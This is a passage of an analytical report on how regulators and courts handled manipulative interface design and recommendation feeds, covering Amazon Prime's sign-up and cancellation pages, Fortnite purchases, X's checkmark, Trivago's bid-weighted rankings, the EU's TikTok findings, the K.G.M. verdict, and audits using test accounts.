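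Shoppers who clicked the link saw two more offers on the final page, a button for a free trial and a delivery option that included a free trial. In a later phone version, a panel with the sign-up button covered the lower half of the screen, so people could join without scrolling down to the full terms.

Amazon's orange button and faint link resemble the mild design in Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment, which more than doubled the share of people who kept an identity-theft plan. Amazon's offer was easier to refuse because refusing took only one click, but the page also described the membership as free shipping.

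### Six clicks to cancel

Amazon called its cancellation process Iliad and used it in the United States from 2016 until spring 2023. On a computer, a member had to click at least six times:

1. Open the Prime account page, which was the eleventh link in the third column of a menu.
2. Open a smaller menu called "Manage Membership".
3. Click "End Membership", which opened another page and didn't end the membership.
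4. Get past a page about the benefits the member had used. Only the middle one of three buttons led onwards.
5. Get past a page offering annual payment and discounts, again with the middle button.
6. Choose among five options on the last page. Only the last one, "End Now", cancelled at once, though another ended the membership at the next billing date.

On a phone, the process took at least eight clicks. Joining took one or two.

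The middle button in step 4 for years had labels such as "Cancel My Benefits", although it only opened the next page. Amazon changed the wording to "Continue to Cancel" in 2021 after the European Commission raised concerns, but kept the old labels in the United States until October 2022. According to the FTC, an internal working group found that some members left the process early because they thought they had already cancelled.

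Members could also type "cancel membership" into Amazon's search bar, and Alexa, the company's assistant, would answer with a link that led to the same pages. A law limited to interactive AI might have covered Alexa's answer but not the pages.

### What Amazon's tests showed

Amazon judged the team that ran Prime by how many subscribers Prime had, and a separate design team partly by how many customer frustrations it removed. The two teams disagreed about what to do when a clearer page brought in fewer subscribers.

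In 2018, Amazon tested clearer wording on a small share of US customers. The orange button offered to start a free trial, the link to decline said only "No Thanks", and the price appeared outside the small print. Sign-ups fell, though the public version of the complaint omits the figures. Executives then discussed how many sign-ups Amazon was willing to lose to prevent unintended ones, and the Prime team dropped the changes. In 2019, Russell Grandinetti, a senior vice president, told the team to improve the process "while not hurting signups".

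That instruction ruled out any real solution, because if some people were joining by mistake, a page that prevented those mistakes would bring in fewer members. Amazon nonetheless introduced a clear "No thanks" button and a visible price across the United States in September 2020. Sign-ups fell again, Prime was on course to miss its financial targets, and executives reversed the changes that December. The FTC demanded documents in March 2021, and in May Amazon decided to change both the sign-up and cancellation pages.

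These tests counted only sign-ups, so they couldn't show how many of the missing members would have joined by mistake. When Amazon surveyed people who cancelled, many said they had never meant to join. The court also cited evidence that many people who entered Iliad without completing it used no Prime benefits in the next 90 days. People who had decided to keep the membership would probably have used it. But several Amazon employees testified that only a small number of customers had joined unintentionally.

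When designers asked about dark patterns, Neil Lindsay, then the executive in charge of Prime, allegedly replied that people who had joined unknowingly would see how good Prime was and stay. That defence justifies a sign-up by what people want afterwards, but US law requires companies to get customers' consent before charging them for a subscription.

### What the law required and what the judge decided

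The FTC relied mainly on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 (ROSCA). It applies when an online seller treats a customer's silence as agreement to pay, as with automatic renewals. The seller must clearly disclose all material terms before obtaining billing details, get express informed consent before charging, and provide a simple way to stop the charges. These duties apply regardless of whether the seller uses AI or intends to manipulate anyone.

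The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2024) let the FTC's case against Amazon proceed. On 17 September 2025, five days before the trial, Judge John Chun ruled that Amazon had broken the law in one respect, by collecting payment details on one page and disclosing Prime's terms on the next. ROSCA requires the terms to come first. Images of the pages were enough to prove this violation, so the FTC didn't have to show that anyone had misunderstood them.

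Judge Chun left the more contested points to a jury: whether the terms were clear, whether customers gave informed consent, and whether cancelling was simple. Amazon had evidence that shoppers understand an orange button next to a "No thanks" link and can find their way through Iliad. It also pointed out that members could cancel by phone, email or chat. The FTC replied that members rarely used those methods, and the judge thought a jury could infer from this that most people didn't know about them.

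Both sides relied on experts, and the judge required more than their opinions. He excluded an engineering consultant who offered only his expertise and experience to rebut the claim of dark patterns (Koenig, 2025, *Amazon's 'Dark Patterns' Expert Nixed From FTC Prime Suit*). He let a marketing professor testify for Amazon because the professor's analysis was relevant and reliable (Mealey's, 2025, *Motion To Exclude Amazon Expert Marketing Testimony Denied In FTC Suit*).

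He also ruled that Lindsay and Jamil Ghani, another Prime executive, would be personally liable if Amazon was. They had controlled the pages and received repeated reports of the problems, and the FTC didn't have to prove that they intended to deceive anyone.

Amazon argued that ROSCA violated its right to free speech. Judge Chun disagreed because the law regulates how companies sell things online and burdens speech only incidentally. States that regulate feeds have a harder case to make, since courts may treat the ordering of posts as expression.

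### What the settlement changed

Amazon settled with the FTC on 25 September 2025, three days after the trial began. Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025) puts the total at $2.5 billion, made up of a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion for customers. Two executives pay nothing, but they must comply with the order for three years.

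According to Willkie (2025), Amazon must provide a clear button for declining Prime, prominently disclose all material terms, and let people cancel in much the same way as they joined. A supervisor oversees the refunds. These terms regulate the pages but not the objective behind them, so Amazon can still judge Prime by its number of subscribers and test which permitted design attracts the most.

TV Tech's *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion to Settle FTC Case* gives an estimate of 35 million affected customers, which works out at about $43 each. FOX 13's *Amazon to pay $2.5B for tricking customers into Prime memberships, FTC alleges* reports that some customers would automatically get up to $51 if they had joined through certain pages between June 2019 and June 2025 and had used few Prime benefits. The settlement therefore relied on low use as a sign that someone hadn't wanted the membership.

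The settlement may not deter a company of Amazon's size. The whole amount equals about five weeks of Prime subscription fees, which the FTC put at $25 billion a year. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion Over Prime Subscriptions* quotes Amazon as saying that it had "always followed the law". California Insider's *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion to Settle FTC Claims* reports Amazon's claim that the terms largely matched the process it already used. If they did, the investigation changed the pages more than the settlement did, because Amazon had shortened Iliad in 2023 under pressure from regulators.

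### The fate of the click-to-cancel rule

The FTC had also tried to write a rule for every company. Its click-to-cancel rule of October 2024 would have required sellers to make cancelling a subscription at least as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck down the rule on procedural grounds on 8 July 2025, days before its main provisions were due to take effect. The FTC had not published the preliminary analysis of costs and alternatives required for rules that affect the economy by more than $100 million a year. It took the first steps towards a new rule the following winter.

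The Amazon case could continue because it rested on ROSCA, a law passed by Congress. Amazon argued in its defence that the FTC had needed a broader definition in the 2024 rule to cover automatic renewals, so ROSCA must not cover them. Judge Chun replied that the 2024 rule couldn't change the meaning of a law passed in 2010.

Proskauer's *Beyond the Click-to-Cancel Rule* (2025) says the FTC found its power in the Amazon settlement. Like the click-to-cancel rule, the settlement imposes a duty to make cancelling easy, but only on Amazon. The FTC would have to investigate each of Amazon's competitors separately.

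### Purchases at the press of one button

The FTC brought a case against Epic Games, which makes the video game *Fortnite*, over a layout that led to charges players had not agreed to. The FTC alleged that the game's buttons were so confusing and inconsistent that players could buy an item with a single press. Some did so while waking the game from sleep mode, waiting for it to load, or trying to preview an item with a neighbouring button. Until 2018, children could also use a saved card to buy the game's currency without a parent's approval.

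The FTC said Epic had received more than a million complaints about unwanted charges. Epic had also hidden the refund option so well that no player found it in one round of its own testing. When customers disputed a charge with their card company, Epic locked their accounts, which cut them off from everything else they had bought.

In December 2022, Epic agreed to pay $245 million in refunds. (A separate penalty of $275 million concerned children's privacy.) The order, final since March 2023, bars Epic from charging people without their affirmative consent and from locking accounts over disputed charges. By June 2025, the FTC had sent out nearly $200 million in refunds.

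The legal basis was the general ban on unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A button layout can meet this test even if all the text on the screen is true.

### X's blue checkmark

Twitter, now X, used to give blue checkmarks to prominent accounts after verifying who ran them. After Elon Musk bought the company in 2022, it began selling the checkmarks to subscribers. On 5 December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million in its first decision that a company had broken the DSA. About €45 million was for the checkmark, and the rest was for failings in X's advertising archive and in researchers' access to data.

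The Commission relied on Article 25, the DSA's ban on deceptive interfaces. Anyone could pay for "verified" status, and X did not meaningfully check who was behind the account. This exposed users to impersonation and scams and made it harder for them to judge whether an account was genuine. The DSA doesn't require platforms to verify their users, but the Commission held that a platform may not claim to have verified people when it hasn't.

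X challenged the decision before the EU's General Court in February 2026. It could argue that consumer law already covers the checkmark, which would exempt it from Article 25. Most people who see a checkmark aren't buying anything, but X could cite the Commission's own broad reading of consumer law.

The Commission didn't need a randomised experiment for this case. It could compare what the checkmark implied with what X actually checked.

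### What the authorities had to show

| Interface | Main objection | Main evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime sign-up | Late disclosure and missing consent | Order of the pages, company tests, surveys of people who cancelled | Judge ruled on the late disclosure; Amazon settled the rest |
| Prime cancellation | Obstruction | Number of steps, use of benefits after failed attempts | Settlement |
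| *Fortnite* purchases | Missing consent | Complaints, tests with players | Settlement |
| X's checkmark | False impression | The symbol's meaning compared with X's actual checks | Fine, which X has challenged |

No authority had to show that the system was AI or that users had talked with it. Amazon personalised its Prime page using each customer's past behaviour and basket contents, but the ruling didn't depend on how the software chose which version to show. The DFA's proposed blacklist would make some cases even easier.

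These records show what authorities are willing to pursue more clearly than what courts will condemn. The only court ruling against a company among them was about the order of two pages. Swift (2025), in *High-stakes Amazon trial against US FTC could set precedent for subscriptions*, expected the trial to matter well beyond Amazon, but the settlement ended it without a verdict on consent or cancellation. The FTC also objected to the shorter process that replaced Iliad, which by its count still took five clicks on a computer, but other companies can't tell from the case how many clicks are too many.

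Authorities also choose cases they expect to win. The lack of a similar case about a ranking may mean only that such cases are harder to prove, so it is weak evidence that rankings are harmless.

Even the Amazon case depended partly on luck. The FTC alleges that Amazon proposed search terms, and a selection of employees' files to search, that would miss the most important documents, and that it produced fewer than 9,000 documents in the first year. In March 2022, Business Insider published leaked material from which the FTC learned what to ask for. The FTC says the unlawful sign-ups began in 2014, eleven years before the settlement. In that time, a platform could change the weights in its ranking formula thousands of times.

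### Why a ranking is harder to bring to court

Amazon's sign-up pages varied between customers and over time, but most versions had a bright button, a faint option to refuse and terms in small print. A judge could see these features in a few screenshots. Personalised rankings shown to different customers may share only the objective the system optimises for, which doesn't appear on the page.

If a shop puts its most profitable headphones first for customers it predicts won't compare prices, a screenshot would show no obvious false impression unless the page misdescribes the order. It would also be hard to show that the shop lacked the customer's consent or obstructed them, because the customer agrees to the purchase and can scroll down or leave at any time.

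An authority would instead have to show that the shop used its prediction to exploit these customers, and that they would have bought something else under a different ranking. To show this, it would need the shop's predictions and an experiment on the ranking. Amazon had tested clearer versions of its sign-up page, so the FTC could compare the original with those. A shop that only tests one profitable ranking against another has no such comparison to offer, so the authority would need the power to order a test.

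## Enforcement against rankings and feeds

In August 2018, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued Trivago, a hotel price comparison site run from Germany. It won its case over the site's ranking without ordering a test. Trivago had told people what its site would do for them, so the ACCC could compare that promise with the company's own data. Cases about social media feeds rarely involve such a promise. The European Commission has instead accused TikTok of failing to manage the risks of its feed, and a woman in Los Angeles has sued Meta and Google over the design of Instagram and YouTube.

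### What Trivago promised and how it chose an offer

Trivago told Australians in television advertisements that it compared prices "for the exact same room" and made it easy to find the ideal hotel "for the best price". The Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V* (2020), the judgment on whether Trivago broke the law, describes the site at the time. Each hotel's listing showed prices from several booking sites. Trivago highlighted one price in large green type above a "View Deal" button. Three others appeared beside it in smaller type, and the rest were behind a "More Deals" button. A higher price appeared in red above the green one, and was sometimes for a more expensive type of room.

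Booking sites paid Trivago whenever someone clicked on their offer, even if that person didn't book. Each site bid an amount per click. If the bid was below Trivago's minimum, the offer didn't appear, however cheap it was. An algorithm scored each offer based mainly on its price and the site's bid, and Trivago highlighted the offer with the highest score. The algorithm also used an estimate of what Trivago would earn from showing each offer, based on the bid and the predicted chance of a click.

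The ACCC objected to Trivago's advertisements, its comparison with the red price and its choice of which offer to highlight for each hotel. It didn't object to the order of the hotels, so the case is a less direct guide to long results pages.

### Why two experts disagreed about the same formula

Each side hired a computer scientist to work out how much the payments mattered. The two experts reached very different answers from Trivago's data for four cities on three dates. To see how, consider a simplified case where the score is five times the bid minus the price.

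| Booking site | Price | Bid per click | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $200 | $1 | −195 |
| B | $202 | $2 | −192 |
| C | $260 | $3 | −245 |

Site B wins despite its higher price because it bid a dollar more than A. But if B raised its price to $206, its score would fall to −196 and A would win. Booking sites know that a high price rules them out, so the serious contenders end up with similar prices, and the winner depends on their bids.

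Bajanov, the ACCC's expert, trained a model to predict which offers had won. In that model, the bid accounted for 53–59% of the result and the price for about 1%. Parkes, Trivago's expert, changed the prices and bids and recalculated the scores. He found that price accounted for 46–60% and the bid for 34–45%. He compared Bajanov's approach to a study of flats in a neighbourhood where all the rents are about the same. Such a study would find that tenants care more about natural light than about rent, even though the rents are similar because tenants care so much about them.

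Justice Moshinsky, who heard the case, accepted that both methods were valid for different questions and did not choose between them. Even by Parkes's method, the bid was a "very significant factor". Rod Sims, the ACCC's chair, went further than the judge in the agency's *trivago misled consumers about hotel room rates*, saying that the rankings were "based primarily" on who would pay most.

The algorithm chose an offer over a cheaper one in 66.8% of listings, a simpler count that mattered more to the outcome. The chosen price was within 1% of the cheapest in 63.1% of listings, but more than 10% higher in about one in nine. When the algorithm passed over the cheapest offer, the winner had made a higher bid 95.9% of the time.

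Trivago replied that a more expensive offer could be the better one, and that a high bid was a sign of quality. Parkes checked 85 listings in which the highlighted offer cost at least 1% more than the cheapest one displayed. Where he found a significant difference in extras such as free breakfast or free cancellation, it favoured the highlighted offer. This did not persuade Justice Moshinsky, because neither expert knew how booking sites set their bids, and Parkes had not estimated what the extras were worth. Trivago also said that it adjusted bids for the quality of each booking site's web page, but called no employee to explain how, so the judge did not count this in its favour.

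### When a layout makes a promise

Trivago admitted that its claim to find the cheapest rates quickly and easily was misleading, but denied that highlighting an offer amounted to a claim. The judge disagreed, finding that the green type, the size of the price and the white space around it gave the overall impression that the highlighted offer was the best for the hotel, either on price or for some other reason. A Trivago employee had written in an email that changes to fonts or colours had "a significant impact on user behaviour". In just over a year, people clicked on a highlighted offer in about 20 million sessions, while the "More Deals" list appeared in fewer than 5 million.

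From October 2017, Trivago told people who moved the cursor over an information button that its ranking took account of "compensation" from booking sites. Two months later, the "More Deals" button began to show the cheapest price behind it. The judge thought many people would miss both, and that "compensation" did not make clear that sites were paying Trivago for each click. He found that the layout continued to mislead people until September 2019, well after the "best price" advertisements had ended.

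Under Australian law, the ACCC had to show that the page was likely to mislead an ordinary or reasonable consumer. It did not have to show that anyone had been misled, so it could win without an experiment.

If a shop put its most profitable headphones in a green box at the top of the page, an authority could use the same reasoning to argue that the box presented them as the best. The argument would be weaker for a plain list on the site of a shop that sells only its own stock, because shoppers expect a shop to promote its goods, whereas Trivago presented itself as a neutral helper. It would be weaker still for a feed such as TikTok's "For You", whose name suggests that the videos suit the viewer but is too vague to prove false easily.

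### What the ranking cost travellers

Trivago appealed and lost in November 2020. Justice Moshinsky of the Federal Court of Australia set the penalty at A$44.7 million, or about US$33 million, in *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V. (No 2)* (2022). The ACCC had asked for at least A$90 million, and Trivago had suggested no more than A$15 million.

Over nearly three years, people clicked about 57 million times on offers that Trivago highlighted but that were not the cheapest for that hotel. Trivago and the ACCC estimated that those who went on to book paid A$37 million more than the cheapest offers would have cost, or about A$30 million after cancellations. Only about 3% of clicks led to a booking, so the extra cost before cancellations was a little over A$20 per booking. A loss that small would hardly count as significant harm under the EU's AI Act, but Australian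 consumer law has no such threshold.

The judge inferred that Trivago had caused nearly all of the A$30 million loss, reasoning that people would have chosen the cheapest offer if they had known about it. That estimate is probably somewhat too high. Some travellers might have paid a little more for breakfast or a booking site they trusted, and others might have clicked on the first offer even with an honest label. A randomised comparison with an honest page would have given a better estimate, but the court needed only a rough guide to the size of the penalty.

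Trivago had earned at least A$53 million more from these clicks than it would have from clicks on the cheapest offers. It argued that its real benefit was a profit of about A$1.7 million, because it spent most of its revenue on advertising. The judge considered both figures, noting that the advertising had brought more people to the site. The penalty was less than the extra revenue but about 26 times the profit.

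He also barred Trivago for five years from presenting a highlighted offer as the best one when it isn't. The order did not require Trivago to change its formula, so it could continue to favour booking sites that pay more, provided it no longer implied that the highlighted offer was the cheapest or most attractive.

### The finding on TikTok's addictive design

The Commission's case against TikTok rests on the DSA's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, and doesn't depend on a false statement. According to PPC Land, the Commission opened its investigation on 19 February 2024. It has since issued several preliminary findings. TikTok can inspect the evidence and reply before the Commission decides whether the company broke the law.

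In February 2026, the European Commission objected to TikTok's addictive features, including its recommender system (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). It said TikTok had failed to properly assess how these features could harm users' physical and mental wellbeing, disregarding signs of compulsive use such as how long children spend on the app at night and how often people open it. It also said TikTok's safeguards don't work well enough, because users can easily dismiss the screen-time tools and parents need time and skill to set up the parental controls.

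The first charge is much easier to prove than the second. The Commission can read TikTok's risk assessment and see whether it covers night-time use. To show that a screen-time reminder is ineffective, it needs to know what people do after they see one. It says it used TikTok's internal data, published research and interviews with experts on behavioural addiction. Proving that the design causes compulsive use is harder still. On that point, the notice says only that, according to research, constant rewards "may lead to compulsive behaviour".

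The Commission suggested that TikTok disable infinite scroll over time, adapt its recommender system, and introduce effective breaks, including at night. TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and said it would challenge them, according to AsiaOne's *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026).

A second set of findings, in July 2026, concerned the protection of minors. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) describes the case as being about safeguards on minors' accounts, and *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026) describes it as being about children's privacy. The case therefore has less to do with how TikTok ranks videos.

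### The finding on TikTok's rabbit holes

The third set of findings, on 6 November 2026, is about the ranking itself. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which the feed recommends more of one type of video the more a user interacts with it. The Commission thinks this can harm people's mental health when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image, especially for children and vulnerable adults.

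Officials told journalists that this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged the engagement-based recommendation system of a major social media platform. They knew of no similar case brought by another authority. The February findings had also covered the recommender system, but only as one of several features.

Martin reports that the investigators deliberately chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, such as those in the "what I eat in a day" and "SkinnyTok" trends. One such video may be harmless, but officials said that hundreds or thousands in a row negatively affect people's mental wellbeing. This choice lets the Commission avoid the question of which videos TikTok should remove. It also makes harm harder to prove, because the Commission can't point to any particular video that TikTok should never have shown.

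The two charges, inadequate assessment and inadequate safeguards, are the same as in February. On assessment, the Commission said that TikTok had identified some of the problems itself but had not analysed them properly. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, examines the company's 2025 risk report, in which TikTok calls such sequences "Concentrated Content" and accepts that repeated viewing may harm wellbeing. That admission should make it harder for TikTok to deny the risk. But TikTok rates these sequences only as part of a broad category that also includes dangerous challenges and social comparison, with a risk of medium-high before safeguards and medium after them. The report provides little information on how often similar videos follow one another, or whether they become more extreme.

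TikTok's main safeguard, which it calls dispersion, spreads out similar videos. Isola points out that the report supports its lower rating with figures on how many rule-breaking videos TikTok removed, whereas dispersion deals with videos that break no rules. Suppose a teenager's feed contains 40 weight-loss videos one evening, and TikTok removes two for breaking its rules. Those would count as two successes in the removal figures, although the teenager could still watch the other 38.

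The Commission considers dispersion ineffective. It also found that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that tapping "not interested" stops working after a while. According to Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026), a blog post that quotes the Commission's press release at length, this happens because the algorithm puts viewing time ahead of the user's choice to see less of something. Suppose a tap on "not interested" takes 3 points off a topic's score, and each video on that topic watched to the end adds half a point. Six such videos would cancel the tap, though the user never withdrew the request.

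Officials said that psychologists, psychiatrists and specialists in system design had helped them study about 20,000 videos. They said investigators also had TikTok's internal documents and data, but had not needed the exact algorithm. That is plausible, since the two experts in the Trivago case studied the same algorithm and still disagreed about what mattered most. Investigators can find out how repetitive a feed is by watching what it recommends, but they can't learn from this alone how the repetition affects people. The Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them, which also prevents outsiders from judging how strong its evidence is.

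TikTok may have better evidence on this question. Martin cites a Bloomberg report on an internal review. According to the report, TikTok made design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects but withheld them from a control group of about 10% of its users. Chase Nasca, who died by suicide in February 2022, aged 16, was in that group. He had been watching a succession of videos about sadness and suicide. The review can't show whether the changes would have saved him. But if TikTok chose the control group at random, comparing it with other users could show how much the changes reduced repetition, and whether users who had them did better on measures TikTok records, such as use of the app at night.

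### What the Commission wants TikTok to change

The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on preferences that users state explicitly, stop using watch time as a signal for recommendations, make its controls easier to use and test the algorithm regularly. Removing watch time would change the feed much more than adding an off switch for autoplay. In the earlier example with two candidate items, removing it from the formula reversed their order.

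However, it might not end the rabbit holes. A like also counts as a sign of interest, so someone who likes sad videos could still get more of them. TikTok could also weight likes and shares to keep people watching as long as possible, so viewing time would still be the objective even if it were no longer a signal. Regular tests could detect this if they measured how repetitive the feed had become.

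One argument against breaking up such sequences is that someone recovering from an eating disorder may want to hear from many people in the same position. A rule on repetition would probably treat their videos like the ones that made the illness worse. Explicit preferences would help because users could ask for videos they find useful, though people who are unwell may also ask for videos that harm them.

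TikTok said the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and distorted how its platform works. It also said it gives users "direct and intuitive control". If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. As of early November 2026, the Commission had made no final decision on any of the three sets of findings.

The Commission opened parallel proceedings against Meta in May 2024 over Facebook and Instagram. AsiaOne reported in November 2026 that the Commission was still investigating whether their recommendation systems lead users into rabbit holes. Officials said they were looking beyond TikTok but declined to discuss other companies. They also said that the TikTok investigation had directly inspired a provision of the proposed KIDS Act that would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend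 content to children.

### The K.G.M. trial in Los Angeles

In the United States, people who say social media harmed them have themselves sued the companies. A 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M. brought the first case to reach a jury in a large group of California lawsuits. She testified that she began using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9, according to The Washington Times (2026). Her lawyers argued that Google and Meta had designed these services in ways that made her addicted and severely damaged her mental health.

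After a trial of almost seven weeks, the jury reached its verdict on 25 March 2026, its ninth day of deliberations. Huamani and Ortutay (2026) report that it found both companies negligent in the design or operation of their platforms and found that they had failed to warn of the dangers. Good Morning America reported that ten of the twelve jurors sided with K.G.M. on every question about negligence and warnings. A California civil verdict requires nine.

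The jury awarded K.G.M. $3 million for the harm she suffered and held Meta 70% responsible and Google 30%. According to the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, the jury also found that both companies had acted with malice, and added punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against Google. Meta therefore owed $4.2 million in total and Google $1.8 million.

These sums are tiny for either company, but K.G.M.'s trial was a bellwether, a test case that helps both sides judge what similar claims are worth. *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that the verdict could affect thousands of similar lawsuits. The verdict doesn't bind the juries in those cases, which will involve different plaintiffs.

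The verdict is also limited as evidence against rankings. The jury found each company negligent in "design or operation", which could mean the recommender system, autoplay, notifications or several features together. The verdict therefore doesn't establish that a feed with the same ranking but no autoplay would have been negligent.

Both companies said they would appeal, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). Meta said that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". That is true, but California law requires only that the company's negligence was a substantial factor in the harm. Google said that YouTube is a streaming platform, not a social media site, but this matters little if the harm came from features such as autoplay, which streaming platforms can also have.

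A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for failing to protect young users from child predators. That case rested on consumer protection law, and the jury found that Meta had misled people about how safe its platforms were. It resembles the Trivago case more than K.G.M.'s because the authorities could compare Meta's public statements with what it knew.

### Whether the law protects a feed's design

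US law gives platforms two defences that TikTok doesn't have in Europe. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post, so a platform is generally not liable for a harmful video that someone else made. The other defence is the First Amendment's protection of free speech, which companies have also invoked against state laws on feeds.

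K.G.M.'s lawyers avoided both defences by objecting to the services' design rather than to particular videos. In October 2023, Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who oversees the California lawsuits, had allowed the negligence claims to go ahead. She reasoned that the features in question allegedly harmed users regardless of what they were watching.

This reasoning fits autoplay better than ranking. Autoplay starts the next video whether it is about cooking or self-harm, but a ranking affects people mainly through the videos it selects. The European Commission's complaint about rabbit holes depends on what the videos are about, since the Commission doesn't object to a feed full of cooking videos. An American plaintiff making the same complaint would have to explain why it wasn't a complaint about videos made by other people.

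Federal appeals courts disagree about whether Section 230 protects rankings. *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) concerned a ten-year-old girl who died after TikTok recommended a video of a choking challenge. The Third Circuit held that TikTok's recommendations were its own expression, so Section 230 did not protect them. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), the Fourth Circuit held that arranging and recommending posts is part of publishing them, so Section 230 protected Facebook's algorithm.

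If a platform's ranking is its own speech, the platform can invoke the First Amendment but may lose the protection of Section 230. If the ranking only responds to what users do, the free speech defence is weaker, as the Supreme Court's opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* suggests, but the platform can argue that it merely passes on what others have posted. The title of the ABA Journal's *Verdicts against Meta, YouTube reshape legal protections for Big Tech* is premature because a jury's verdict can't settle how far these protections reach. An appeal in K.G.M.'s case would give higher courts a chance to do so.

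### What each case had to prove about causation

| Case | Ground | What had to be shown about cause and effect | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivago | False impression of a ranking | That the page was likely to mislead; the judge inferred the loss when he set the penalty | Final, A$44.7 million penalty |
| TikTok's design and rabbit holes | Failure to assess and reduce risks | That the feed creates a risk to users in general, and that the safeguards don't reduce it enough | Preliminary findings |
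| K.G.M. | Negligent design and failure to warn | That negligence was a substantial factor in harming one person | Jury verdict; both companies said they would appeal |

K.G.M. had the hardest task, because even a perfect experiment on a feed wouldn't show how it affected a particular person. Suppose an A/B test found that 5% of teenagers with autoplay developed a serious sleep problem, compared with 4% of those without it. For every five teenagers with autoplay and a sleep problem, four would probably have had the problem anyway, and the test can't identify the fifth. A regulator can act on that difference, which would amount to 20,000 people in a country with two million teenage users. But a plaintiff has to persuade a jury with evidence about her own life, such as when her problems began and what happened when she stopped using the app.

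The Commission doesn't have to identify a victim, but it must defend its claim that repetition harms people. If it fines TikTok and the company goes to court, TikTok will probably dispute that claim, because the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that the feed repeats itself. TikTok could cite the feed experiments that found no effect on average wellbeing, though those experiments tested other changes to feeds and could have missed serious harm to a small group.

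The ACCC had the least to prove, but a company can often avoid a case like Trivago's by promising less. If Trivago had called itself an advertising service and shown every offer in the same plain type, it could have kept the same ranking formula, and the ACCC would have had little to compare the ranking with. Promising less would not help a platform as large as TikTok, because the DSA requires it to manage risks whatever it promises.

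## Audits, risk reports and user controls

The European Commission could demand TikTok's internal documents when it investigated the company's feed. Academics and journalists usually have to study feeds from outside, with test accounts or data that users hand over. Since late 2025, researchers in the EU have also been able to apply for platforms' internal data. The largest platforms must assess their own risks every year and pay an independent auditor to check their compliance.

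### Automated test accounts

In an audit with test accounts, researchers create new accounts, program software to use each one in a set way, and compare the recommendations shown to accounts that differ in one respect. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube, used machines in Kyrgyzstan with Kyrgyz as the preferred language. It used each account only once so that earlier sessions couldn't affect later ones.

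Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, tested whether TikTok users can get rid of a topic they no longer want. Each run had three stages:

1. An account watched 25 search results about cooking, fitness or sports betting. It then scrolled through 200 videos in its feed, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest.
2. The researchers copied the account's feed history to several new accounts. For the next 200 videos, some of these skipped everything, while others watched each video on the topic and then marked it "Not Interested".
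3. For a final 200 videos, some accounts carried on as before and others went back to watching the topic.

TikTok's feed adapted quickly. In the first stage, sports betting made up 44.5% of the feed for an account that had shown interest in it and 1.5% for one that had not. In a separate test of how well users could reject a topic, cooking filled 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching it, 16% for those that skipped it, and 4.75% for those that tapped "Not Interested". The last figure was close to the level for accounts that had never shown an interest in cooking.

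Since these accounts watched each video before rejecting it, the taps must have outweighed the viewing time, at least at first. That complicates the Commission's view that TikTok puts viewing time ahead of a user's request to see less of something. But when accounts stopped tapping and went back to watching, the topic returned in 5 of 15 runs, compared with 11 of 15 for accounts that had only skipped. A return isn't always a failure, because someone who starts watching cooking videos again may want more of them. But if someone is trying to give up gambling, one lapse could fill their feed with betting videos again.

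The main weakness is that the accounts weren't real users. They never liked a video or followed anyone, and they rejected a single topic more persistently than most users would. Kaplan and colleagues don't claim real users would get the same results. Their statistical test also treats each video as an independent observation, although an account's response to one video affects the next, so the results are probably less certain than the test suggests.

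Researchers can also use test accounts to check whether a platform meets a specific legal duty, such as the DSA's ban on showing minors advertisements based on profiling. Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026), in *The DSA's Blind Spot*, ran three pairs of TikTok accounts for ten days. The accounts in each pair had the same interests, but one was presented as a minor's and the other as an adult's. Of the 7,095 videos they collected, 1,346 contained some form of advertising. In line with the ban, the advertisements that TikTok sold did not follow the minors' interests. But influencers' and brands' own promotional posts did follow those interests, five to eight times as strongly as the advertisements TikTok sold followed the adults' interests.

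The DSA doesn't count those posts as advertisements, because nobody pays TikTok to show them. Three pairs is a small sample, and a feed that shows beauty videos to a teenager who likes them will naturally include some promotional ones. But the teenager still sees advertising matched to their interests, and an auditor who checked only TikTok's advertising system would find nothing wrong.

Platforms can make such audits harder. Kaplan and colleagues had to get around the TikTok app's security to record its traffic, and an update could block this method. A platform that learned to recognise test accounts could also show them a milder feed than other users see.

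### Data donated by users

EU data protection law lets people request a copy of the data a company holds about them, which they can then donate to researchers. Zannettou and colleagues (2024) collected TikTok histories covering 9.2 million videos from 347 users in this way. They found that people's daily use rose the longer they had been on the app. The data can't show whether the recommendations caused the rise, because nobody can observe how the same people would have used TikTok over those years with a different feed. People who lost interest in TikTok were also less likely to be in the sample.

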